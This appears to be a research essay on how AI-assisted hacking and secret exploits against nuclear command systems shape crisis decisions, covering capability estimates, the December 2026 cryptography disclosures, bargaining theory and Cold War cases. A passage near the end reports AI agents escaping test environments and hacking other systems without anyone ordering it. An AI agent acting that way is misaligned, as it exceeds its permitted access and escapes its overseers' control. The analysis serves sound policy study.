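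A model's ability also depends on the instructions, supporting software and number of attempts its users give it, and on whether a human expert steps in when it gets stuck. Even AISI, which could run the models as often as it liked, was not sure it had got the best results from them on Zero Energy. A foreign government with access to the same model therefore cannot learn what its rival could do just by running its own test, because the rival's hackers may be better or worse at getting results from the model.

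Computing power limits how many copies of a model a state can run at once. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run on Zero Energy, $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 runs. With that budget, a state might attack thousands of networks or make thousands of attempts on one. A rival could not tell from the cost which the state would choose, and repeated attempts on a well-guarded network might alert its defenders.

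Estimates also go out of date quickly. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, those tasks will be about eight times as long by the time an intelligence estimate is fourteen months old. By contrast, a state needs years to build a field of missile silos, and satellites can photograph the work. In June 2026, intelligence officials from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that "The timeline is not years, it is months" before AI could threaten advanced systems, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

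Each published test covers one model on one network, and none has yet covered a nuclear command system. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that assessments of it are imprecise and often wrong. They expect states to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power. They are mainly concerned with AI far beyond today's, but their point applies at least as well to hacking, where success depends as much on the target as on the model.

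### What outsiders can and cannot estimate

Foreign governments still have a good deal of evidence about a rival's AI. A large data centre is conspicuous and uses a lot of electricity, and anyone can test a public model.

| What an outsider can examine | What it can estimate | What it cannot tell from this |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and chip purchases | Roughly how much computing power a rival has | How much of it goes to hacking, and how good the models are |
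| Public and open-weight models | A minimum level of skill that almost any state could reach | How much more a rival's specialists get out of the same models |
| Published tests | How one model did on one network | How a withheld model would do, or how any model would do on a military network |
| Intrusions that someone has discovered | Methods the rival has used | Intrusions that nobody has noticed |

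A state can assume its rival has access to at least the abilities of public AI models, since even a country with no AI industry can download an open-weight model. The rival's computing power roughly limits how much it can do at one time, but not what it has already prepared. It can write an exploit and keep it for years, and storing it takes almost no computing power. It may also have planted malicious code in a network long ago. Satellites cannot photograph either, and counting the rival's chips would not reveal them.

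Spying could give a state some of the information it lacks. Rendall and colleagues mention writers who think that espionage would quickly wipe out any lead in AI. A state that had stolen its rival's best model could test it, which would give much better evidence than any published score. But the state would still not know what the rival had already found with the model. It also could not easily tell the rival what it had learned, because the rival would then look for the leak.

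An inspector who finds one exploit also learns little about how many others exist. Counting the missiles at a base is useful because missiles are large and have to be stored somewhere, but an exploit can be kept on a memory stick and copied easily.

### Four separate unknowns

A government worried about its rival's hacking has several questions to answer, and answering one often does little to answer the others.

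A state doesn't know which models its rival can use, which exploits the rival has stored or which networks it has already entered. These capabilities threaten a nuclear force at different speeds. A strong model might produce an exploit in days, an attacker with a stored exploit still needs a way into the network, and an intruder already inside may need only an order to act.

A state also does not know whether its rival's tools would work. Lindsay points out that even the best hackers make mistakes, especially in complicated systems they do not fully understand. The rival may not know either, because it cannot rehearse freely on the real target.

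A rival's behavior also depends on whether its leaders trust their tools. An exploit that they wrongly believe works could make them as bold as one that does, and they may never use a working exploit if they doubt it. To predict what they will do, the government would need to know what their advisers have told them and how much of it they believed. That evidence would be harder to get than technical evidence, and the leaders' confidence could change overnight.

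Lastly, a state doesn't know which of its own flaws its rival would use. This is the only unknown it can do much about alone, by searching its own systems with the best models it can get. Fixing a flaw defeats every exploit that depends on it, no matter who holds the exploit. But the state can't be sure it has found every flaw. If a system had fifty usable flaws and the state found and fixed forty-five, it couldn't tell whether five remained or none, and a rival with a better model might find the other five.

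The fourth unknown also causes the cyber commitment problem. If the rival revealed which flaw it relied on, the government could fix it and stop worrying about whether the exploit worked. Learning only that the rival has some exploit would worry the government more without making it much safer.

### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

The events of early December 2026 show how much a foreign government can learn when a discovery is partly public. They concern cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Nuclear command links also depend on cryptography.

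On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects secret American networks, issued a warning with two other government offices after AI companies told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Yet the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to resist future quantum computers. It did not specify which methods the discoveries affected. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher interviewed in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), called such a warning "quite rare".

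The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and concerned algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses, which lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates.

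#### What a foreign government could learn

The most important thing a state could learn is probably that two companies made such discoveries separately. One result might have been luck, but two suggest that models of this generation can do this kind of work. A government with its own capable AI developers would have reason to have them look for the same kind of thing, and Anthropic and OpenAI warned that American labs are not the only ones.

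It could also take the claim seriously without seeing the method. Axios had reported in September that both companies were aiming for record stock market listings, which gave them a motive to appear powerful and responsible. But they also announced that they would move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned, and a company would be unlikely to take on that expense for a bluff. An expensive defensive measure is evidence of a danger even when nobody describes the attack, so it partly gets around the cyber commitment problem.

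The British government has also confirmed the discovery, though not entirely independently. Whitehouse said his agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. He also said he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness, which would remain "the domain of national security". A foreign intelligence service might infer from this that an attack would need a great deal of computing power, or only that the method was still secret.

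Outsiders had a plausible guess at the affected algorithms within hours. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared the NSA's new advice with its usual recommendations and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common way to set up secure connections and sign messages, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, while RSA, an older method, might be fine for a while. The security specialist Bruce Schneier later wrote that a reliable source had told him that one such curve, P-256, was broken, though he noted that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. The NSA could hardly have avoided giving such clues, because it had to tell the operators of American networks what to replace, and that also showed attackers where to look.

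This case also shows that exposure does not always make an exploit worthless. Defenders patched the flaws behind Stuxnet within weeks, but a mathematical weakness in an encryption method cannot be patched, so its users have to replace the method everywhere. Britain has kept its existing timetable for doing so, which gives its highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. An agency that could exploit the weakness might therefore go on using it for years after it became public. It could also decipher messages it had recorded earlier, which no later upgrade would protect. So a state could announce a cryptographic weakness and still threaten to use it, which is the sort of exception Gartzke and Lindsay allowed for targets that cannot repair the damage in time.

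#### What it could not learn

The public statements do not reveal how serious the weakness is. "Significantly weaker" could describe an attack that any intelligence agency could carry out or one that would still take an impractically large amount of computing. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and advised people to assume the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves. These experts did not all have the same information, and a foreign government could not tell which of them had seen the evidence.

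A state could ask its rival for proof, but the rival would find it awkward to provide. For some attacks on encryption, the discoverer can hand over the code and let others check that it recovers secret keys, according to the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), but this also gives away the weapon. The rival could instead decipher a test message chosen by the state. That would prove the ability and keep the method secret, but the state would then know for certain which algorithm to stop using.

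Outsiders also could not tell whether American codebreakers had known about the weakness all along. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security specialist, calls this the question "underneath all of this" (Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*) and says only people with access to classified information can answer it. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as "new" doesn't settle the question, since an agency could have kept an earlier discovery even from a close ally. If the NSA had used the weakness for years and then learned that AI companies had found it too, it might have issued the same warning.

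A rival also could not see what happened to the research afterwards. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography work at the NSA's request. The sources said that Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give it a first look at important findings. Soghoian says the NSA imposed a shutdown, which goes further than the Reuters sources did. The companies' joint statement did not mention a pause.

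A rival could read a pause as a sign that the government wanted the discoveries for itself. Even if every company had stopped, the rival could not know whether government mathematicians had carried on with similar models. The reported dates do give the rival a clue the companies had tried to withhold, since they suggest that at least one important finding came before or during October.

Selective publication makes the problem worse. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described in detail two attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing messages, and the other attacked a deliberately shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use. The company published these harmless findings but withheld dangerous ones. That is sensible,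 but it means that a foreign government reading the published research does not see the discoveries it most needs to know about.

The weakness might not matter to a rival's nuclear force. Elliptic curves mainly help people who have never met agree on a secret key, but a military can distribute keys by hand in advance. A government could inspect its own equipment to see whether its launch orders relied on a suspect algorithm, and replace the algorithm if they did. It would still not know whether the Americans had a usable attack, had recorded its past messages, or had found a different weakness in the replacement.

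## How does not knowing change the incentives in a crisis?

In peacetime, a government that doubts its nuclear command can inspect its equipment, replace a suspect algorithm and wait. In a crisis, it may have only hours to decide whether to give way, hold out or fire first, while guessing what its rival could do to it. Theorists have studied such decisions since the 1950s, mostly with armies and missiles in mind, and they disagree about whether doubt makes a government rash or careful.

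### Why states fight when they could settle

War destroys things that both sides value, so it is odd that governments don't agree beforehand on whatever the fighting would have settled. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) argued that any account of war between rational governments must explain what kept them from reaching a deal that both preferred to fighting.

He imagines two players dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and A and B would suffer losses from fighting equal to shares a and b of whatever they are disputing. Both then prefer peace if A gets a share between p − a and p + b. The larger these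 losses, the wider this range.

Optimism can hide the range of splits that both players would prefer to fighting. If each player is sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies both. Fearon points out that fully rational governments with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement means that each has information the other lacks. They could avoid war by sharing it, but both have reasons to mislead. A weak state gains by seeming strong, and a strong one may hide its strength so that its attack succeeds. Each side therefore gives little weight to what the other says. In July 1914 the German secretary of state told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador to Russia that his country would not tolerate military measures against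 Serbia.

Fearon's example of hidden strength is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, so they saw little need to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan's leaders had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. They were willing to compromise, but the Russians had no reason to believe mere claims of strength, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

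An exploit puts its owner in the same position, because of the cyber commitment problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that state A secretly acquires an exploit that raises its chance of winning the $100 from 50 to 95 per cent. Fighting is now worth $75 to A. State B still thinks the odds are even and won't accept less than $30, so the two demands add up to $105, more than there is to divide. B would settle for a few dollars if it knew about the exploit. But if A revealed it, B would fix the flaw, the odds would return to even, and A could hope for at most $70, which is less than it expects from keeping quiet and fighting.

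B's one clue is that A is refusing a fair split, which should make a rational B wonder what A knows. But a state with no exploit can also refuse, hoping to seem to have one. B therefore faces what Powell (2006) calls a "risk-return trade-off", in which a larger offer makes war less likely but gives more away.

Governments may even create this ignorance on purpose. In the models in *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War*, two states start with no secrets and can invest in arms before they bargain. Each state gains by keeping the other unsure of its strength, although this uncertainty creates a risk of war. In *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013), the threat of a preventive war (one fought to stop a rival from growing stronger) deters a military build-up that everyone can see, and peace holds. But if a build-up might go unnoticed, a state may strike preventively without conclusive evidence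 that its rival is arming.

A hacking programme is among the hardest military investments to observe, and AI might strengthen one within months. Fearon thinks a declining state usually fears an attack less than the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong forum post, applies Fearon's argument to AI far more advanced than today's and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before any state builds it.

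Nuclear weapons make war so destructive that almost any peaceful settlement is better than fighting. An exploit against nuclear command could undo this, because the attacker would expect to suffer less damage in a war while the victim still assumed that war would be ruinous for both.

### Fear of being struck first

Two governments might also fight when neither wants anything from the other. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling imagines going downstairs with a gun to investigate a noise and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and either belief gives him a reason to shoot first.

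In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (RAND, 1958), Schelling asked whether a small chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect as each side feared the other's fear. He found that it does not when both players calculate carefully. In one of his examples, peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. He then supposes there is a known chance that a player will attack without good reason, because of madness, error or a hidden preference for war.

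If that chance is 20 per cent, a player who holds back can expect 0.7 and one who attacks can expect 0.4, so both hold back. Attacking becomes the better choice only when the chance passes 50 per cent. Below that level, each player can see that the other has no reason to attack out of fear, so fear does not build. Above it, both attack at once. Schelling found no gradual shift between these two outcomes.

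The risk of attack climbs again if both governments depend on imperfect warning systems. A radar crew may mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and with the same equipment it can reduce one error only by increasing the other. A government that grows more afraid of attack tells its crews to act on weaker evidence, which makes a false alarm more likely. Its rival sees the increased danger and does the same. Each becomes more likely to attack by mistake, though neither has decided to attack. Schelling notes that both would be safer with less sensitive systems. They would struggle to agree on this because neither could check how long the other's officers would wait or what evidence they would accept.

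Hacking complicates his account in two ways. His calculating players stay calm because each can see how likely the other is to attack without good reason, but governments that hide their exploits can't see the equivalent probabilities. Fear of hacking also changes how much evidence a government requires before it acts on a warning. A government that thinks an intruder may have blinded its radars has reason to act on weaker evidence, which makes mistaken retaliation more likely. If it thinks an intruder may be feeding them false missiles, it has reason to demand stronger evidence, which makes mistaken retaliation less likely.

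Some theorists doubt that fear of a first strike often causes war by itself. Fearon cites Robert Powell's argument that rational adversaries do not fall into Schelling's spiral. He adds that European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in attacking first but had lived at peace with the same armies until that July. In his view, an advantage in going first makes war more likely mainly by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep. If two players are dividing $100, and whoever attacks first has a 60 per cent chance of winning it all at a cost of $20, attacking is worth $40. Only a split that gives each player at least $40 is then safe. If the first attacker's chance is 75 per cent, attacking is worth $55, and no split can satisfy both. An exploit that works only until the target finds the flaw is an advantage of this kind, and it encourages its owner to act soon.

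### A deterrent that has secretly failed

States with nuclear weapons can still compete through brinkmanship, in which each side raises the shared risk of disaster until one gives way. Schelling compares this to two people in a rowing boat. Nobody believes a passenger who says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over", but one who starts rocking the boat is harder to ignore. How far each person will go depends on how bad they think capsizing would be.

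Gartzke and Lindsay fear a secretly crippled deterrent more than an intrusion the target has noticed, because a government that learns its position has weakened may decide to compromise, although it may also panic. A government that doesn't know has no reason to compromise, and it raises the stakes further than it would if it knew.

They predict how a crisis would develop by asking whether the attacker can get into the system, whether the target can detect the intrusion and whether the target can repair the damage.

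| | No real intrusion | Real intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Target detects nothing | Stable deterrence | War |
| Target detects an intrusion but cannot repair it | Bluff, or pressure to use weapons early | Coercion, or pressure to use weapons early |
| Target detects an intrusion and repairs it | Growing hostility | Growing hostility |

A target can "detect" an intrusion that never happened, because its monitoring is wrong or a rival has tricked it. The rival can then bluff and win concessions with an exploit it doesn't have. If the intrusion is real and the target can't fix it in time, the attacker can reveal it and demand concessions. Gartzke and Lindsay expect such opportunities to be brief, since the target can go back on its promises after repairing the system. Either tactic might also convince the target that it must use its weapons or lose them. Even a successful repair does harm, because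 the target now knows what its rival was attempting.

Not knowing can also mislead allies. A state that relies on an ally's nuclear protection may take risks it would avoid if it knew how unreliable that protection was. If the protector secretly has the advantage, its allies may not know why it is so confident, think it is taking reckless risks, and start making their own security arrangements.

The claim that a hidden failure is the worst case depends on two conditions. The crisis must have reached the point of nuclear threats, because a hidden failure does little harm when nobody is challenging the deterrent. The attacker must also trust its exploit. An attacker that thinks its exploit has a one-in-three chance of failing has almost as much reason as its target to back down. An attacker that is confident and right might disarm its target without retaliation, which would be catastrophic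 for the target but not a nuclear exchange. An exchange is most likely when the attacker is confident but wrong, or only partly right.

Gartzke and Lindsay think that as governments gradually realise such attacks are possible, this general worry might make them more careful. But they expect most governments to keep underestimating their own weakness.

### Which pairs of states are most at risk

The danger depends on how well each side can attack, detect and repair. In their 2016 paper, Gartzke and Lindsay expected deterrence to hold best between two strong states. The United States and Russia both have large, varied arsenals and skilled network defenders, so neither could be confident of breaking in undetected. India and Pakistan are also evenly matched, but they have weaker defences and less ability to exploit them, so Gartzke and Lindsay judged that pair slightly less stable. They noted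 that a crisis between India and Pakistan would be dangerous for other reasons too, including short decision times and Pakistan's willingness to shoot first.

They thought a very unequal pair of states, such as the United States and North Korea, was the most dangerous. The stronger state could probably get into the weaker one's NC3 and would be strongly tempted to, because limiting the damage from a war is realistic against a small arsenal. The weaker state probably wouldn't notice and might go to the brink with weapons that no longer worked. By preparing for deterrence to fail, the stronger state would therefore make that failure more likely. Their other example was Israel and Iran, although Iran had no nuclear weapons when they wrote.

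The United States and China fall in between. China would have a reasonable chance of detecting an American intrusion, which makes coercion, early nuclear use or growing hostility more likely than a war in which China never knew of the intrusion. China might also enter American systems to spy. American defenders would probably detect the intrusion, but they could not easily tell whether it was spying or a disruptive attack, because the two use many of the same methods.

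Some details are out of date. North Korea then had about a dozen bombs and no meaningful way to deliver them, but it has since tested missiles that could reach the United States. AI may also change which states fall into which group. A weaker state could use an open-weight model to search its own networks and find an intrusion it would have missed before. That would remove the danger of false confidence, but if the state couldn't evict the intruder, it would face pressure to use its weapons early. Better detection reliably helps only if the state can also repair what it finds.

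### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows how these beliefs interact. All the numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary.

An attacker is considering a strike to disarm its rival. It would gain G. If the rival's retaliation got through, it would suffer damage D, and it estimates the chance of this at s. The strike makes sense only if

G > s × D.

With G = 10 and D = 200, s must be below 0.05, so the attacker has to be more than 95 per cent sure of disabling retaliation.

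Few attackers could honestly be that sure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an attack fails less than one time in twenty, an attacker would need 59 successful tests in a row, and nobody can test an exploit 59 times on a rival's real command system. Small errors in the estimate can also reverse the decision. Against the rival with four independent channels for its launch order, an attacker with a 98 per cent chance of blocking each channel has an overall chance of about 92 per cent and should hold back. At 99 per cent each, the overall chance is about 96 per cent and it should strike. An adviser could hardly tell 98 per cent from 99. If the true overall chance were 80 per cent but the leader believed it was 96, the leader would accept an expected loss of 40 for a gain of 10.

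The defender fears that an attack is coming and puts the chance at q. It would lose H if the attacker hit it first, and F if it struck first, since some of the attacker's weapons would survive to hit back. It does better by striking first only if

q × H > F.

With H = 100 and F = 80, the probability the defender assigns to an attack, q, must exceed 0.8. Ordinary doubts wouldn't bring it close to that.

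Suppose the defender has an exploit of its own and trusts it to cripple the attacker's retaliation, which reduces F to 20. It then expects to do better by striking first whenever q exceeds 0.2, whereas before q had to be close to 1. The defender's trust in its exploit is enough to lower this threshold, even if the exploit doesn't work and the defender has learned nothing new about the attacker.

The defender's estimate q depends mostly on what it believes about the attacker's beliefs, because the attacker strikes if its leaders think that s is below 0.05, whatever s really is. If the defender sees a 60 per cent chance that the attacker has an exploit, and a 50 per cent chance that its leaders would trust the exploit enough to strike, then q is 0.3. At that value, the defender should wait if it expects to lose 80 by striking first, but strike if it expects to lose only 20.

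The attacker can reason in the same way. If it sees a 10 per cent chance that the defender will fire first, and would lose 100 if hit first, it loses 10 on average by waiting. Striking now avoids that loss as well as gaining 10, so the attacker needs to be only 90 per cent sure that its exploit will work, down from 95. If it sees a 30 per cent chance, 80 per cent is enough. A defender that works this out has reason to raise q. Schelling's calculating players avoided this spiral because each could see the other's numbers. Here, neither side knows how much the other trusts its own exploit, so it can only guess how close the other is to striking.

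The same reasoning suggests some ways to calm a crisis. A defender can lower its estimate q if it learns that the attacker's leaders distrust their exploit, even if the exploit works. An attacker has little reason to strike if it believes the defender's retaliation would get through, even if that belief is wrong. Reassurance therefore has to change what the other side believes, which repairing a system in secret does not do.

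The arithmetic includes only two choices, striking and waiting, although a government in a crisis can also raise its alert level, disperse its missiles, negotiate or back down. It treats retaliation as all or nothing, but a single surviving submarine might do more damage than a few surviving silos. It also leaves out a leader's horror at starting a nuclear war. A leader who counted starting one as a loss in itself might set F at 150 and, with H at 100, would never strike first, however likely an attack seemed.

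The model also assumes one clear-headed decision-maker on each side. Gartzke and Lindsay warn that a half-understood intrusion would confuse decisions and make accidents more likely. Johnson and Tierney (2011) argue in *The Rubicon Theory of War* that once people have made a decision, they become closed to new evidence, more optimistic and surer of their control over events. A leader who had already decided to strike might therefore set s too low. No adviser could give s or q as a number in a real crisis, but governments still have to make the comparisons, and the formulas show which beliefs would change their decisions.

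### Fear, caution and false confidence

Schneider and colleagues drew their three possibilities (early use, caution and misplaced certainty) from rival theories about new weapons and war.

Several prominent writers have argued that uncertainty could push states toward pre-emption (striking because an attack seems imminent). Robert Jervis argued that when a state can't tell whether a rival's weapons are meant for attack or defence, even states content with the status quo may end up at war. Ashton Carter, later the US defense secretary, warned in 1987 that the people running nuclear command systems could fear the systems' vulnerability enough to consider striking first. The political scientist Stephen Cimbala applied this to hacking, suggesting that a state which suddenly found holes in its warning systems might "press the preemption button" instead of waiting to retaliate. CSIS's *Cyber-Nuclear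 Nexus* suggests that the mere existence of cyberattacks can create enough doubt to trigger escalation, even if no attack takes place. It also predicts that states will build more missiles as insurance, which rivals could take as a threat.

The worked example only partly supports this view. Doubt raises q, but when striking first is almost as bad as being struck, q has to be very high before pre-emption is the better choice. Writers who expect doubt alone to produce a first strike rarely explain why the frightened state would expect its own attack to succeed. If hackers may have crippled its command system, the state also has reason to doubt that its weapons would launch when ordered.

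Others expect uncertainty to produce restraint. *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* (Bas and Schub, 2016) argues that states on average behave more prudently when a war's outcome is harder to foresee. Fearon's model offers a reason. A government that dislikes gambling accepts a wider range of deals than one that considers only the average result, and it becomes more willing to settle if a new technology makes both total victory and total defeat more likely. A nuclear attacker has even more reason for caution, because attacking is a mistake even if s is only slightly above 0.05. However, this caution protects a state only if its rival has doubts, which it may not.

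Mitzen and Schweller (2011), in *Knowing the unknown unknowns*, argue that misplaced certainty can lead to deliberate pre-emption or inadvertent escalation, because people in dangerous situations long for certainty and may convince themselves that they have it. Daniel Altman made a similar argument about military planners, who have psychological and institutional reasons to be too optimistic about their own campaigns. Carter, whom Schneider and colleagues also cite on the fear of vulnerability, worried that confidence in being able to cripple a rival's nuclear command might encourage a deliberate attack.

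In *Are You Certain?*, Schub argues that certainty makes peace more likely when the evidence justifies it, as Fearon's theory predicts, but can make war more likely when leaders think their information is more precise than it is. He finds this error most common when governments exclude their senior diplomats from the assessment, and when leaders have no experience of combat. Secrecy about hacking makes governments more likely to exclude diplomats. If only a few officials know an exploit exists, the people best able to judge how the rival would react may have no chance to question the assessment.

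The three predictions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different beliefs. Doubt about whether one's own exploit works encourages restraint. Fear that a rival's exploit works can push a government towards striking first, but in the worked example, modest fear did this only when the government was also confident in its own exploit. Misplaced confidence can therefore lead a modestly fearful government to strike first when it otherwise would not. The worst combination would be two governments that each doubt their defences but are confident in their hackers.

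Leaders could also move from fear to overconfidence during the same dispute. *The War Puzzle Revisited* (2023), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes a pattern in which states are fearful in peacetime but overconfident on the eve of war. Its example is Russia, which feared for its security and then invaded Ukraine in 2022 expecting a quick victory. A government might likewise worry for years about intruders in its command system and become overconfident only when its own hackers offered a way out of a crisis.

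## What do past episodes show about hidden threats to nuclear command?

No state is publicly known to have disrupted a rival's nuclear command during a crisis between them. The closest cases are a Cold War programme that East German spies uncovered, computer failures that looked like missile attacks, a fault that cut communication with fifty American missiles, reported sabotage of North Korean missile tests, and Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian radars and bombers. In each case, officials had to decide how seriously to take a possible threat to a nuclear force.

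### Entanglement, and why spying resembles attack

Where nuclear and conventional forces are entangled, a satellite that watches for nuclear missiles can also detect conventional ones, and a radio network that would carry a launch order may also carry routine orders. Acton (2018) warned in *Escalation Through Entanglement* that non-nuclear weapons could increasingly reach such shared systems, even those in space or far from the fighting.

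*For Better or for Worse* (2019) traces the growing danger to four changes. Conventional weapons, including cyber ones, have become better at damaging command systems. The United States, and probably Russia and China, rely more on equipment that serves both nuclear and conventional forces. The United States has kept fewer backups since the Cold War to save money. All three countries also expect to attack an enemy's sensors and communications in a conventional war.

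Acton calls it an "incidental attack" when a state damages its enemy's nuclear command while trying to win a conventional fight. In his example, Russia attacks the Baltic states. Because NATO has few troops there, the United States would probably strike command systems deep inside Russia to gain time for reinforcements to arrive. American commanders would intend to slow the Russian army, but Russian leaders might mainly notice that their nuclear warning systems were failing.

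New weapons can draw more equipment into a conventional war. A rocket launches a boost-glide weapon, which then glides to its target, and warning radars can hardly detect it. Early-warning satellites would probably be the best way to detect its launch. If the United States deployed such weapons with conventional warheads, Russia's early-warning satellites would take on a new role in conventional war, and American commanders would have a reason to attack them.

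To disrupt a network, an attacker first has to enter it, learn how it works and leave malware behind. Armed forces call this operational preparation of the environment. Spies take many of the same steps, so the people running the network often can't tell spying from preparation for an attack. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) describes two ways this could lead to war. A state might use force first because it correctly recognises a rival's preparations, or because it mistakes spying for preparation.

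Analysts may need longer to work out what a piece of malware does than leaders have to make a decision, as Acton explains. Even if the malware can only spy, the intruder could come back through the same flaw with something more harmful until the defenders find and fix that flaw. Finding an intruder is also alarming in itself because it shows a state that some of its defences have failed, whereas a state that hides its launchers from satellites rarely learns whether the camouflage worked.

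The chance of attack that officials infer from an intrusion depends heavily on what they already believe. Suppose, with invented numbers, they think a rival enters their networks to spy nineteen times for each time it prepares an attack. If both kinds of intrusion leave the same traces, an intrusion means a 5 per cent chance of attack. In a crisis, the same officials might think the two purposes equally likely, and identical malware would then mean a 50 per cent chance. In the earlier worked example, firing first became the better choice once the chance of attack passed 20 per cent for a defender that trusted its own exploit, and 80 per cent for one without such an exploit.

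Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, reject much of this argument. They say that it relies on a mistaken "use it or lose it" logic, that states have often used dual-capable systems without causing nuclear escalation, and that such systems may even strengthen deterrence. Their historical point is a good answer to the fear that an enemy will panic whenever a nuclear-capable bomber takes off. It is weaker evidence about attacks on an enemy's warning and command systems, Acton's concern, because states have rarely attacked a nuclear rival in that way.

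### Intrusions that nobody ordered

A state might also find an intrusion that its rival never intended, because malware aimed at a conventional military network could spread to a nuclear one. Isolating the nuclear network helps, but complete isolation is hard. Acton points out that every nuclear state except Britain has delivery systems that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and these are one place where the two networks may connect.

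The intruder could also be a third party. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to enter American nuclear systems. If the United States found malware there during a confrontation with one of them, it might blame that country for malware another had planted. Acton describes this as a modern version of catalytic war, the Cold War fear that China might fire on one or both superpowers and trick them into destroying each other. He considers the original fear absurd because China would have suffered from such a war too, but spying could start one without any country intending it.

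American officials made a mistake of this kind in February 1998. While the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, they discovered that someone had hacked military networks, and Richard Clarke, a White House official, recalled that they "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. The error did little harm because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the Americans had time to investigate. But Acton notes that investigators need time to identify a hacker confidently, and they may not have it in a crisis.

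AI agents have broken into computer systems without any person ordering it. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, according to a Reuters report on the European Commission's plans to investigate both companies. The basic methods that models used in that summer's security tests would be unlikely to get an agent into a nuclear command network. But a more capable agent might get into a defence contractor's network, or into a conventional military system linked to a nuclear one.

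If an American company's agent did this in China during a dispute over Taiwan, the American government would truthfully deny ordering the intrusion, but it would issue the same denial if it had ordered it. It might not know what had happened until the company checked. Investigators often identify hackers partly by their tools and habits, which would reveal less if people in many countries used the same model.

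Such cases might also be easier to clear up than ordinary spying. If the agent ran on the company's own computers, the company could have a record of what the agent did and why, and could show it to the victim. An intelligence agency would be very reluctant to share its own records. But the company's record would help only if the Chinese government believed it was genuine and complete. And the developer would have no record if someone had run an open-weight model privately.

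### CANOPY WING and the fear of a disarming strike

During the Cold War, East German spies obtained secret papers, supposedly from someone inside NATO, about an American programme called CANOPY WING. Gartzke and Lindsay list the papers' reported contents, which included plans to short-circuit communications and weapons with microscopic carbon fibres, and to jam communications just before an attack so that the Soviet Union could not strike back. Precision weapons would destroy command bunkers, and computer-simulated voices would give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines.

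According to Lindsay, Warsaw Pact officials said the programme "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines". They had reason to be frightened, because the documents described an attempt to make retaliation impossible. But the documents listed methods without showing which Soviet radios or cables the Americans could disrupt. Soviet engineers could make their systems more robust in general but could not check whether the Americans had working equipment.

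The evidence for CANOPY WING comes from the East German side, and the claim that it was meant to support a surprise attack is an inference. Since jamming achieves little unless a strike follows, Gartzke and Lindsay think CANOPY WING probably accompanied plans to destroy Soviet nuclear forces. They call the details "sketchy" but consistent with other American counterforce plans. They also think it reasonable to assume that the United States has since added hacking to its methods. This is plausible, but the CANOPY WING documents cannot confirm it.

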